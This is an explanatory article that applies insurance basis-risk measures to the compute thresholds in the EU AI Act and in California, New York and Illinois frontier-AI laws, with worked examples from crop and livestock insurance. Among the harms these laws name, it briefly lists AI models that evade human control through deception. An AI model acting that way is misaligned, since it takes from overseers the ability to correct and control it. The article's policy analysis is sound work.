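# Basis risk in AI regulation: how well compute thresholds track the risks they stand for

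## What do compute thresholds regulate, and what is basis risk?

Basis risk is the risk that an index diverges from the loss or hazard it stands for. The term comes from insurance and hedging, where many contracts pay according to a measurement, such as rainfall at a weather station or the price of wheat on an exchange, rather than the buyer's own loss. Similarly, several artificial intelligence laws apply to a model once its developer has used more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold, to train it. Lawmakers were worried about the harm that powerful models might do, and they used computation as a proxy for that harm.

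Suppose a farmer buys a policy that pays if the nearest weather station, ten kilometres away, records less than 300 millimetres of rain in the growing season. One summer, a few heavy storms pass over the station but miss the farm. The station records 340 millimetres, and the farmer's maize dies from drought. The insurer owes the farmer nothing because the policy depends on rainfall at the station, not on the farm.

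Suppose a law imposes safety duties on every developer whose model took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. A developer with a more efficient method trains a model using a twentieth of that amount, and the model can guide an amateur through building a biological weapon. The developer has no safety duties for this model because its training run was below the threshold.

The farmer's contract and the law each use an *index*, a quantity measured in place of the loss or risk itself. The contract's index is rainfall at the station, and the law's is computation. The *trigger* is the value of the index at which a payout or a legal duty begins, here 300 millimetres of rain or 10^26 operations. Both stories end in a *miss*, which is a loss without a payout in insurance and a *hazardous model* below the threshold in regulation. A hazardous model is one whose capabilities could contribute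 to the severe harm that a given law names. The opposite error is a *false alarm*. A farmer can receive a payout without a loss if a passing shower waters the field but not the station. A developer can face every duty in the statute for a model that took a lot of computation to train but could not contribute to any such harm. Insurers have formal measures of how often and how badly an index fails in these ways.

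The comparison with insurance is imperfect in two ways. An insurer pays after the loss, when the farmer knows whether the crop failed, but a safety law has to take effect before the harm, so a regulator must compare the index with a hazard that nobody has yet observed. A farmer also cannot control the weather, whereas a developer decides how much computation to buy and may stay under the threshold on purpose.

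### Counting the computation

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each one is an addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. Engineers also rate chips in FLOP per second, which is easy to confuse with total FLOP. A law-review article, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. In that analogy, a chip's rating is the car's speed. The thresholds in this field all apply to the total.

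A developer can estimate the total for a language model from two numbers. One is the count of *parameters*, the adjustable values inside the model. The other is the count of *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that the model processes in training. For each token the computer first runs the model forwards to predict what comes next, and each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. It then runs backwards through the model to work out how each parameter should change to reduce the error. That takes about twice as much work, another 4 FLOP. So:

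training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) on 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10^13) takes an estimated 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP. This is 10 percent below the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and about one *order of magnitude* (a factor of ten) below the 10^26 that American states use. With 17 trillion tokens, the estimate would be 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP and the European duties would apply.

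The formula is a rule of thumb that leaves out some operations, notably those that relate the tokens of a long text to one another. For models that send each token through only part of the network, the parameter count should include only the parameters each token uses.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) have an annex on training compute. *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, by the law firm BCLP, describes two methods in the annex, working from the model's architecture, as above, or tracking the use of the chips. For example, if 10,000 chips are each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second and each achieve 40 percent of that in practice, together they perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second and reach the same total, 9 × 10^24 FLOP, after about 26 days.

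*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* found no agreed standard for which operations to count toward a model's training compute. Published estimates usually cover only the last full run of *pre-training*, the long first stage of training on a large and varied body of data. The laws cover more than this. The EU's threshold refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training. California's law, which the legal database AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), adds any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification to the original run. A developer who reports only the pre-training figure could therefore place a model below a threshold that it actually exceeds.

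### The thresholds and the harms behind them

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, set the first working compute threshold, a reporting requirement for models above 10^26 operations. The requirement no longer applies. The order described the danger as a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health and safety. Its examples were models that make it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, that enable powerful cyberattacks, or that evade human control through deception.

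For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than its general threshold, because specialised models can be dangerous with very little compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool normally set to avoid toxicity. When researchers reversed that goal, it produced tens of thousands of potentially deadly molecules in less than six hours, including some known biochemical agents.

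President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of frontier AI laws, its 10^26 threshold is still the reference point for most state bills, and the EU's negotiators used it as a benchmark while writing their own rules.

They settled on a lower figure. The AI Act has since been amended, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, keeps the threshold at 10^25. The Act's duties began on 2 August 2025 and, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), became enforceable a year later. California's law has applied since 1 January 2026. New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the current code, the New York State Senate's *Responsible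 AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Illinois's law takes effect the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

| Law | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | What crossing the line triggers | Harm the law names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | In force | A presumption of "systemic risk". The provider must notify the AI Office, test the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack | Significant effects on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, that can spread at scale |
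| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | In force | All developers: a transparency report at release, and incident reports within 15 days. Developers with revenue above $500 million: also a published safety framework and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident involving a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model evading control |
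| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Enacted; starts 1 January 2027 | As in California, with incident reports within 72 hours. Developers above $500 million also file a disclosure statement and help pay for the oversight office | As in California |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | More than 10^26 operations | Enacted; starts 1 January 2027 | As in California, with incident reports within 72 hours. Developers above $500 million must publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year, both from 2028 | As in California |

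These laws mostly require tests, documents and reports for models above their compute thresholds, and none bans a model for exceeding one. The EU's requirements are the heaviest. *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and a duty to mitigate the risks they find. CSIS also puts a lower European threshold at 10^23 FLOP, where lighter duties on technical documentation and copyright begin.

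The thresholds also differ in legal force. In the EU, crossing 10^25 creates a presumption of systemic risk that the provider can contest. The provider has two weeks to notify the AI Office, and may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of some specific characteristic. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, so the EU has ways to correct both false alarms and misses. In the three state laws, 10^26 is part of the definition of a "frontier model", and the definition gives developers no comparable way to contest it.

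The state laws use compute to decide which developers are covered, and revenue to decide which of those have additional duties. SB 53 covers any developer that trains a model above 10^26 operations, although CSIS describes it as covering only developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up with no income that trains such a model must publish a transparency report and report critical incidents, but it need not publish a safety framework or summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* draw the same distinction. The duties most closely related to the harm that worried legislators therefore depend on a second index, company size, which has even less to do with what a model can do.

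The last column of the table matters for measuring basis risk because a mismatch exists only relative to a particular loss, so no single miss rate can describe compute thresholds in general. For example, a model might help a propagandist manipulate voters on a very large scale but be unable to contribute to mass casualties or any other incident in the state laws. CSIS notes that the EU's code of practice for these models covers large-scale manipulation, while the American bills do not. If the model took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, it would fall below both the EU and California thresholds, which is a miss for the EU but the correct result for California. If it took 2 × 10^26, it would exceed both, which is the correct result for the EU but a false alarm for California.

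All four laws also cover only general-purpose models, which can handle a wide range of tasks. A model that only designs molecules falls outside them no matter how much compute its developer uses. Changing the threshold would not close this gap, because it comes from how the laws define a model.

California's politicians knew that compute was an imperfect index of risk. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill with a similar threshold, and warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones it covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which also used a threshold of 10^26 operations. In the bill's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may eventually pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more legislation.

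### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers still had practical reasons to choose compute. They considered it because it tends to rise with capability. Two people who apply the same counting rules to the same training run should also get roughly the same total. A developer knows that total early. The EU's drafters explain in the Act's preamble, in a passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, that training takes considerable planning, including allocating computing resources in advance, so a provider can tell before training ends whether its model will cross the threshold. Outsiders can check the total, for instance against the records of the company that rented out the chips. And because a training run near the frontier costs millions of dollars, a high threshold spares universities, small firms and individual researchers without separate exemptions.

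An insurer prefers a rain gauge for much the same reasons. Reading a gauge costs almost nothing, while sending an assessor to every field is slow and invites disputes. That convenience brings basis risk, and the drafters differed in how much attention they gave to it. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 every year, and the statute lists the factors it must consider, which are comparable thresholds elsewhere, the views of stakeholders, whether a developer can know its status before training, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The list does not include how closely the definition follows the catastrophic harms in the same statute. Recital 111 of the EU's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya also reproduces, does set a standard of fit: thresholds "should be strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the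 associated systemic risk.

The abstract of Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* defends compute as the most suitable metric currently available for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, but also calls it "an imperfect proxy for risk". They would use the threshold as a first filter to decide which models regulators should hear about and examine, and let later evaluations determine the safety measures. On that view, a false alarm should mean some testing and paperwork for the developer. Missing a risky model is harder to correct, because a model below the threshold may never reach the evaluation that would have exposed the risk.

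## How is basis risk measured in insurance and hedging?

Hedgers usually measure basis risk by how closely an index follows the loss across all years. Economists who study insurance for poor farmers have moved towards measures that count only years of serious loss. The same contract can score well on one kind of measure and badly on the other. This matters for compute thresholds because most of the laws that set them target rare disasters.

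### Hedging effectiveness

A farmer who will sell wheat after the harvest can guard against a fall in price by selling *futures*, contracts that fix a price now for wheat delivered later. If the price falls, the farmer earns less at the local mill but profits on the futures. The profit rarely matches the loss exactly, because the futures follow the price on an exchange and the mill sets its own price.

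The farmer has to decide how many tonnes of futures to sell for each tonne of wheat. Call this number the hedge ratio, h, and write S for the change in the mill's price and F for the change in the futures price. The farmer's income per tonne then changes by S − hF. The *variance* of that change, meaning its average squared distance from the mean, is:

Var(S − hF) = Var(S) + h² × Var(F) − 2h × Cov(S, F)

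The last term contains the covariance, which is positive when the two prices tend to move together. Selling more futures adds variance through the second term and removes it through the third. The total is lowest at the *minimum-variance hedge ratio*:

h* = Cov(S, F) / Var(F)

This is also the slope of the line that best predicts changes in the mill's price from changes in the futures price. Writers commonly credit this result to Ederington's 1979 work, although *Hedging with Two Futures Contract* points out that Johnson and Stein knew it in the early 1960s.

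A farmer who uses h* is left with a variance of Var(S) × (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the two price changes. *Hedging effectiveness* is the share of the original variance that the hedge removes:

effectiveness = 1 − Var(hedged) / Var(unhedged) = ρ²

*The Hedging Performance of the New Futures Markets* (Ederington, 1979) proposed this measure, and *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Futures Hedging* (Lien, Lee and colleagues, 2012) calls it the most popular way to judge how useful a hedge is.

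Suppose the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is $20 a tonne for changes in the mill's price and $25 a tonne for changes in the futures price, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The best hedge ratio is 0.8 × 20 / 25 = 0.64, so a farmer with 1,000 tonnes of wheat should sell futures on 640. This reduces the variance from 400 to 144, which makes the hedge 64 percent effective and leaves 36 percent of the variance in place. Selling futures on all 1,000 tonnes would leave a variance of 225.

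The farmer also has to estimate h* from past prices. Miffre notes that the usual regression assumes the two prices will keep the same joint distribution, and that it can give a poor hedge when the gap between them is volatile.

### The share of variance left uninsured

Shenoy and Korb, in *The Market Potential for Area–Yield Crop Insurance*, apply the same idea to crops. They divide a farm's yield into an expected amount, a part that moves with the index, and a remainder that the index does not explain. Then:

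basis risk = variance of the unexplained remainder / total variance of the yield

The ratio is 0 for a perfect index and 1 for a useless one. If a farm's maize yield has a variance of 0.50 and rainfall at the gauge accounts for 0.20 of that, pests, hail and everything else account for the other 0.30. Basis risk is then 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. For a single index fitted by regression, the ratio equals 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the index and the yield. This is the share of the variance that would remain under the best hedge.

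A correlation is easy to confuse with its square when calculating basis risk. Shenoy and Korb put the basis risk of rainfall insurance for maize at 0.67, citing two earlier studies that they say found a correlation of about 0.33 between rainfall and output. Their formula subtracts the squared correlation from 1, so it gives 0.67 only if 0.33 is already squared. If 0.33 is the correlation itself, basis risk is 1 − 0.33² = 0.89.

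They use the figure as a benchmark for another index, the average yield in a zone around the farm. In their model of Ghanaian maize, average yield does better than rainfall only if each zone has no more than about 5,000 farmers. The average for a larger zone is too weak a guide to any one farm's yield, but farmers in a very small zone could collude to manipulate the average. The insurer has to balance basis risk against manipulation. If rainfall insurance is really as poor as 0.89, average yield would still do better than rainfall in larger zones.

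The ratio assumes that payouts are scaled to suit each farm, but real contracts apply one schedule to everybody. Jensen, Barrett and Mude (2014), in *Basis Risk and the Welfare Gains from Index Insurance*, give the variance for a buyer with loss L whose contract pays the index value I:

Var(L − I) = Var(L) + Var(I) − 2 × Cov(L, I)

An insurance contract that pays an amount I, set by an index, reduces the variance of a farmer's net loss only if Var(I) is less than twice the covariance between I and the loss. If the loss and the payout each have a variance of 100 and their correlation is 0.4, the covariance is 40. A farmer who pays a premium for this contract then faces a variance of 100 + 100 − 80 = 120, compared with 100 without insurance.

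### Clarke's four states

Variance treats an unpaid loss and an unneeded payout as equally bad. Clarke (2011), in *A Theory of Rational Demand for Index Insurance*, keeps the two errors apart. In his model a loss either happens or does not, and the contract either pays or does not. He writes p for the probability of a loss, q for the probability of a payout, and r for the probability of a loss with no payout. These three numbers fix the probabilities of all four combinations. With p = q = 0.10 and r = 0.04 they are:

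| | No payout | Payout | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | r = 0.04 | p − r = 0.06 | p = 0.10 |
| No loss | 1 − q − r = 0.86 | q + r − p = 0.04 | 1 − p = 0.90 |
| Total | 1 − q = 0.90 | q = 0.10 | 1 |

The miss rate is r / p = 0.04 / 0.10, so 40 percent of losses go unpaid. If the index were independent of the loss, r would be p × (1 − q) = 0.09 and the miss rate would be 90 percent, so this index is much better than chance.

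Other summaries of the same table give a different impression. The contract gives the right result in 92 percent of seasons, but nearly all of those have no loss and no payout, and a contract that never paid anyone would be right in 90 percent. The correlation between loss and payout is (0.06 − 0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.90) = 0.56, which makes the uninsured share of variance 0.69. A buyer can work out the chance of being paid after a loss only from r and p.

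### Why the most cautious buyer wants no index insurance

Suppose a farmer has $1,500, could lose $1,000 of it, and buys cover for the full $1,000. The premium is the expected payout multiplied by m, the insurer's mark-up. With m = 1.5 it comes to 0.10 × $1,000 × 1.5 = $150. The farmer ends the season with one of these amounts:

| Outcome | Probability | Without insurance | With index insurance |
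|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, no payout | 0.04 | $500 | $350 |
| Loss, payout | 0.06 | $500 | $1,350 |
| No loss, no payout | 0.86 | $1,500 | $1,350 |
| No loss, payout | 0.04 | $1,500 | $2,350 |

An infinitely risk-averse buyer compares options only by their worst outcomes and picks the least bad. Ordinary insurance pays after every loss, so the first row of the table would not exist. At the same premium, full cover would raise this buyer's worst outcome from $500 to $1,350, so the buyer would insure fully.

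With index insurance, the first row is possible. The worst outcome is $500 for the uninsured farmer and $350 for the insured farmer, who loses the crop, pays the premium and receives nothing. Half as much cover would cost $75 and make the worst outcome $425. Every dollar of cover lowers the worst outcome, so the best amount to buy is zero. A subsidy does not change this if the farmer still pays something, and neither does a better index unless it reduces r to zero.

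Clarke proves that demand falls towards zero as risk aversion grows without limit. He also finds that, for two standard families of preferences and a premium above the expected payout, demand first rises with risk aversion and then falls. Field researchers in India had been puzzled that the most cautious farmers bought the least rainfall insurance, and some blamed distrust or poor understanding of the product. In Clarke's model, very cautious farmers may buy less insurance even when they fully understand it.

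Clarke also derives a price at or above which no risk-averse person should buy the contract. In the example, a farmer who suffers a loss has a 60 percent chance of receiving $1,000, so the average payout after a loss is $600. If the premium is $600 or more, the farmer pays at least as much in bad seasons as they receive on average. In general, demand is zero when r ≥ p × (1 − qm), which in the example means when the premium is at least six times the expected payout.

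Real contracts can stop being worth buying at a much lower premium. Clarke compared maize yields in 31 subdistricts of an unnamed developing country with what weather contracts sold there would have paid. The contracts would have paid nothing for five of the 13 lowest yields among 261 records. On these data, a risk-averse farmer should buy nothing once the premium exceeds about 1.75 times the expected payout. He cites seven unsubsidised products in India with premiums between 1.75 and 5.26 times the expected payout.

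A government may judge the contract differently from the person who buys it. If the poverty line in the example is $1,000, an uninsured farmer has a 10 percent chance of falling below it and an insured farmer has a 4 percent chance. An official who counts poor households would want everyone covered, although the households that still fell below the line would be poorer than if they had no insurance. Clarke notes that subsidizing the insurance can meet the official's target even if every buyer would rather have the cash.

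### Measures for catastrophic years

The abstract of the published article *A Theory of Rational Demand for Index Insurance* (Clarke, 2016) adds a simple ratio for monitoring basis risk. *How to Measure Whether Index Insurance Provides Reliable Protection* (Morsink, Clarke and Mapfumo, 2016), a World Bank paper, turns this approach into two indicators that a donor or regulator could calculate. Both indicators depend on a definition of catastrophic loss, which in the paper's main example is losing more than 70 percent of the average harvest.

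probability of catastrophic basis risk = catastrophic losses without a payout / all catastrophic losses

catastrophic performance ratio = expected payout after a catastrophic loss / commercial premium

If the $1,000 loss in the earlier example counts as catastrophic, the first indicator is 0.04 / 0.10 = 40 percent, the same as the miss rate. The second is $600 / $150 = 4, so after a catastrophe the farmer receives an average of $4 for each $1 of premium. Clarke's price limit corresponds to a ratio of 1.

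Morsink and colleagues applied both indicators to 270 rainfall-index products in one Indian state, using nine years of harvests. The 2,430 records included 148 catastrophic harvests. In 75 of these, the product paid nothing or less than the premium, so the probability of catastrophic basis risk was 51 percent. The products made significant payouts in 801 of the other 2,282 records. A farmer's chance of a significant payout was therefore 49 percent after a catastrophic harvest and 35 percent after any other.

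The performance ratio was 1.01, so farmers who had lost most of their crop got back roughly what they had paid in. That ratio is probably too high, because the yields were averaged over whole subdistricts, which hides the worst losses on individual farms.

These results depend on what counts as a payout. When Morsink and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the Indian data and counted any payment, however small, the estimated probability of catastrophic basis risk dropped from 51 to 33 percent.

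They also distinguish between *insured peril basis risk*, which compares the payout only with losses from the danger named in the contract, and *production smoothing basis risk*, which compares it with all losses of output. In their example, a farmer in northern Ghana insures her maize against too little rain and then loses it to locusts and floods. The contract worked as written, so it failed only by the second measure. She is still worse off than if she had not bought it. An insurer can defend the first measure in court, but the second is the better guide for a government that wants to reduce poverty.

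One contract rarely provides enough data for either indicator. A contract that pays about once in ten years takes decades of records to judge, and by then farmers will have changed their methods. Morsink and colleagues therefore pool many similar contracts. *Measuring Index Insurance Quality* (2017) extends this line of work by tracing payouts at every level of loss and weighting each level by its probability.

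### How a high correlation can hide failure

Correlation is a poor guide to catastrophic years partly because there are few of them. Suppose that in 100 seasons a farm loses nothing in 50, half its crop in 48, and 90 percent of its crop in two disasters. Index A matches the loss exactly in the 98 other seasons but reads zero in the disasters. Index B reads zero in those 98 seasons and 90 percent in the disasters. The correlation with the farm's losses is 0.88 for A and 0.35 for B. A therefore scores far higher on hedging effectiveness, even though only B registers the disasters.

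Teh and Woolnough (2019), in *A Better Trigger*, confirm that a higher correlation between index and loss does not necessarily make a better index. They rank one trigger above another only if every risk-averse buyer would prefer it, so they leave a pair unranked when buyers with different degrees of caution would disagree. Louaas and Picard (2022), in *On the design of optimal parametric insurance*, prove that if one set of measurements contains all the information in another and more, the best contract based on the more informative set is at least as good for every risk-averse buyer. They do not account for the cost of the extra measurements.

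*Tail dependence* describes how an index behaves in the extremes. Take the worst 5 percent of years for the farm and find how many of them are also among the worst 5 percent for the index. Then repeat this for the worst 1 percent, the worst 0.1 percent, and so on:

tail dependence = the limit, as u approaches zero, of P(index in its worst share u, given a loss in its worst share u)

If the loss and the index follow a joint normal distribution (the two-variable version of the bell curve) with a correlation of 0.8, the index tracks the loss less closely in worse years. When the loss is in its worst half, the index is also in its worst half about 80 percent of the time. This figure drops to about 50 percent for the worst 5 percent, about 38 percent for the worst 1 percent, and about 26 percent for the worst 0.1 percent. For any correlation below 1, it approaches zero as the cutoff becomes more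 extreme.

An index can be more reliable in the worst years than a normal distribution with the same correlation would suggest, because a severe drought may cover a whole region and dry out both the gauge and the farm. A buyer therefore can't judge from correlation alone how reliable an index is in the worst years. Measuring the tail directly means relying on the few extreme years on record, so the estimates are uncertain. In the Indian data, the fitted curve of payouts against harvests was almost flat, which means farmers received about as much per dollar of premium after a good harvest as after a catastrophic one.

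### Livestock insurance in northern Kenya

Since 2010, herders in the Marsabit region of northern Kenya have been able to buy insurance against livestock deaths. Satellites measure how green the vegetation is, and a formula converts this into a predicted death rate for each administrative division. The contract pays when the prediction exceeds 15 percent. Its designers fitted the formula to records of past herd losses to minimise basis risk, so its basis risk should be close to the lowest that an index of this kind can achieve.

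Jensen and colleagues compared the index with the losses of 736 households over eight half-year seasons. They divided each household's basis error into two parts:

household loss − index = (household loss − division average) + (division average − index)

A household's basis risk has two parts. *Idiosyncratic* error is the gap between the household's loss and the average loss in its division, which no index for the whole division can remove. *Design* error is the gap between the division's average loss and the loss the index predicts, which a better index could remove. Suppose the index predicts that 25 percent of animals will die, but the division loses 30 percent and one household loses 50 percent. That household's idiosyncratic error is 20 percentage points and its design error is 5.

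Jensen and colleagues counted four misses and eight false alarms in the index's 32 readings (four divisions over eight seasons). Even so, the published article, *Index insurance quality and basis risk* (Jensen, Barrett and Mude, 2016), reports that the insurance removed an average of 63 percent of the risk that households shared with their neighbours in seasons of heavy loss.

Most of the risk was not shared among households, and insured households still carried an average of 69 percent of their original risk from heavy losses. Drought killed more animals than any other cause, but losses differed from herd to herd, and the household characteristics that researchers could observe explained very little of the difference. Shared risk made up less than 15 percent of total risk in five of the 16 localities surveyed and more than 40 percent in four.

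The Kenyan data also contain cases of Clarke's worst state. In 16 of 5,888 observations, a fully insured household would have ended the season below zero because it had lost nearly all its animals, owed a premium, and received little or no payout. The true number may be higher, since the researchers had to leave out households that had no animals in one of the survey rounds.

Variance would have been a misleading measure of the insurance's value here. At the commercial premium, full insurance raised the variance of outcomes by 4.7 percent, so by hedging effectiveness it was worse than no insurance. But part of that increase came from households that received more than they had lost. Jensen and colleagues estimated the value of the cover to each household and found that most were better off with it, even at prices above the commercial rate.

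### Malawi's missed drought

In 2015 the government of Malawi bought drought insurance for the coming season from African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency whose insurance company covers governments. According to *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a critical report for the charity ActionAid, Malawi paid a $4.7 million premium for a policy that would pay up to $30 million if a computer model estimated that drought had affected more than 1.39 million people. The model compares satellite rainfall measurements with the water a reference crop needs, then uses poverty data to convert the shortfall into an estimate of the number of people affected.

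The rains failed across most of the country. In May 2016 the government and aid agencies judged that 6.5 million people needed food assistance. The model's estimate was 20,594 people, less than 2 percent of the trigger, so the policy paid nothing.

African Risk Capacity (2016) then investigated and confirmed that the model was set up for the wrong variety of maize. It was based on maize that takes 120 to 140 days to grow, but in recent years many farmers had switched to a variety that takes 90. The two need rain at different times, and the rainfall that season was especially bad for the faster one. VOA reported that the slower maize survived the drought, but most farmers had not planted it. The satellite figures matched Malawi's own rain gauges, so the index measured rain accurately, but the relationship between rain and harvest had changed.

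African Risk Capacity owed nothing under the original policy, so a payout depended on its willingness to amend it. It did so after correcting the crop assumption, and announced a payout of about $8.1 million in November 2016. Reeves reports that the money arrived in January 2017, nine months after Malawi declared an emergency, and puts the cost of the whole drought response at $395 million, of which the payout covered about 2 percent.

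Reeves blames major defects in the model, the data and the process. The insurer rejected those findings and said it had worked closely with Malawian experts to adapt the model to the country. The disagreement matters for deciding who was responsible, but the payout depended on the model and its inputs together, so the gap between the payout and the loss is the same either way.

However, the gap between 20,594 and 6.5 million overstates the model's error. Malawi's previous harvest had also been poor and its grain reserve was almost empty, so some of the 6.5 million people would have needed help even after a milder drought. In Morsink and colleagues' terms, the lower figure concerns the insured peril, while the higher one includes losses from other causes.

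Reeves describes an earlier case of basis risk in Malawi, a four-year scheme that used a national average of drought conditions. It never paid out, even when there were droughts, because good rain in one part of the country always offset the dry weather in another.

Malawi's government did not renew its policy for the 2016–17 season, although Capacity4dev lists the country as a member of the insurance pool again in more recent years. African Risk Capacity now compares the model's estimates with information from the ground in each country at the end of every insured season, according to its *Africa RiskView End of Season Report* (2021).

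## How can these measures be applied to a compute threshold?

A regulator can check a compute threshold much as an insurer checks a rainfall contract, if someone can identify which models are hazardous. If no one can, the regulator can still measure how much compute varies among equally capable models. No published work seems to have applied the term "basis risk" to AI laws, so the application below is new.

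*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the same problem in legal terms: rules that rely on a proxy fail when the proxy stops serving the rule's purpose. It uses two terms from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. A rule is underinclusive if it leaves out cases that its purpose would cover (misses), and overinclusive if it includes cases that its purpose would not (false alarms). A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is both, because some people drive dangerously below 55 and some drive safely above it. The insurance measures add a way to count and weigh these errors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) also connects insurance with advanced AI, but it examines when buying insurance reduces harm, not how well a legal proxy fits.

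### Translating the terms

| Index insurance | Compute threshold | How well the terms match |
|---|---|---|
| Index (rainfall at the station) | Training compute | Well, except that developers control the index |
| Trigger (300 millimetres) | The number in the statute, such as 10^25 or 10^26 | Well |
| Payout | Legal duties to test, report and protect the model | Loosely, because duties are meant to prevent harm |
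| Loss (a failed harvest) | Hazard, meaning the model's ability to contribute to the harm that the law names | Loosely, because someone has to estimate it in advance |
| Premium | The cost of compliance and enforcement | Loosely, because developers bear much of the cost and the public gets the protection |
| Loss without a payout | A hazardous model below the threshold | Well |
| Payout without a loss | A model above the threshold that is not hazardous | Well |

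The entry for loss needs the most care. Morsink and colleagues distinguish between losses caused by the danger named in a contract and all losses of output, and AI laws need the same distinction. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* objects that a small model in a sensitive setting can do as much harm as a large general-purpose one. If a small model wrongly denies thousands of people a benefit, AI regulation as a whole has failed, but this doesn't count as a miss for a California law about mass casualties and billion-dollar damage.

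Even for the harms a law names, compute is only indirectly related to the hazard. *Training Compute Thresholds* describes a chain in which more compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean greater capability, and greater capability tends to mean greater risk. Each imperfect link weakens the relationship between compute and risk. If each of the three links had a correlation of 0.8, and compute were related to risk in no other way, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51, and compute would explain only 26 percent of the variance in risk.

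### An example with 40 invented models

In a hypothetical example, developers have released 40 models, and a law sets one compute threshold. Twelve models are above it. Ten of the 40 are hazardous, and six of those ten are above the threshold.

| | Above the threshold | Below the threshold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Not hazardous | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 12 | 28 | 40 |

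The law misses four of the ten hazardous models, so the miss rate is 4 / 10 = 40 percent. It covers six of the 30 models that are not hazardous, so the false-alarm rate is 6 / 30 = 20 percent. A developer above the threshold might instead point out that half of the 12 models the law covers are not hazardous.

For the correlation, give each model a 1 or a 0 for being hazardous, and another 1 or 0 for being above the threshold. The share of models with a 1 for hazard is 0.25, the share with a 1 for compute is 0.30, and the share with both is 6 / 40 = 0.15. Then:

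correlation = (0.15 − 0.25 × 0.30) / √(0.25 × 0.75 × 0.30 × 0.70) ≈ 0.38

Squaring this correlation gives about 0.14, so the threshold explains about 14 percent of the variance in hazard. By the hedger's measure, that makes it a very poor hedge. But a regulator who picked 12 of the 40 models at random would find three hazardous ones on average, while one who used the threshold would find six.

Overall accuracy is no more informative. The law gives the right result for 30 of the 40 models, but a law that covered no models would also give the right result for 30.

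### Weighting misses by severity

The miss rate counts every hazardous model equally, although one might help a criminal steal from a few companies and another might help start a pandemic. A regulator who can estimate the expected harm from each model (its probability multiplied by its size) can use a weighted version:

severity-weighted miss rate = expected harm from missed models / expected harm from all hazardous models

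Suppose nine of the ten hazardous models each have an expected harm of 1 unit and the worst has 20, for a total of 29. The four hazardous models that the threshold misses then have a combined expected harm of 4 units if the worst model is above the threshold, and 23 if it is below.

| | Miss rate | Correlation | Severity-weighted miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst model above the threshold | 40% | 0.38 | 4 / 29 = 14% |
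| Worst model below the threshold | 40% | 0.38 | 23 / 29 = 79% |

The miss rate and the correlation are the same in both cases, yet the law prompts scrutiny of most of the expected harm in one and very little of it in the other. The size of this difference depends on the weight given to the worst model, which is hard to estimate. If that weight were 5 units instead of 20, the two results would be 29 and 57 percent.

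Insurance researchers have also looked for measures that treat errors unequally. Maier and Scherer (2025), in *Expectiles as basis risk-optimal payment schemes in parametric insurance*, square the gap between loss and payout and allow a heavier weight on underpayment than on overpayment. *NatPar* (2026) argues for reporting the whole distribution of gaps between loss and payout instead of any single summary number. For a compute threshold, that would mean listing the models it missed with an estimate of the harm each could do, so that readers could see whether the most dangerous model was among them.

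### When nobody can label the hazard

All of these measures need a list of hazardous models. Without one, a regulator can group models by capability and see how much their compute differs. Call this the *equal-capability spread*:

equal-capability spread = log10(compute at the 90th percentile) − log10(compute at the 10th percentile), among models of equal capability

The spread is measured in orders of magnitude. A spread of 0 would mean that equally capable models all took the same compute to train, and a spread of 2 would mean that training compute differed a hundredfold between the two percentiles.

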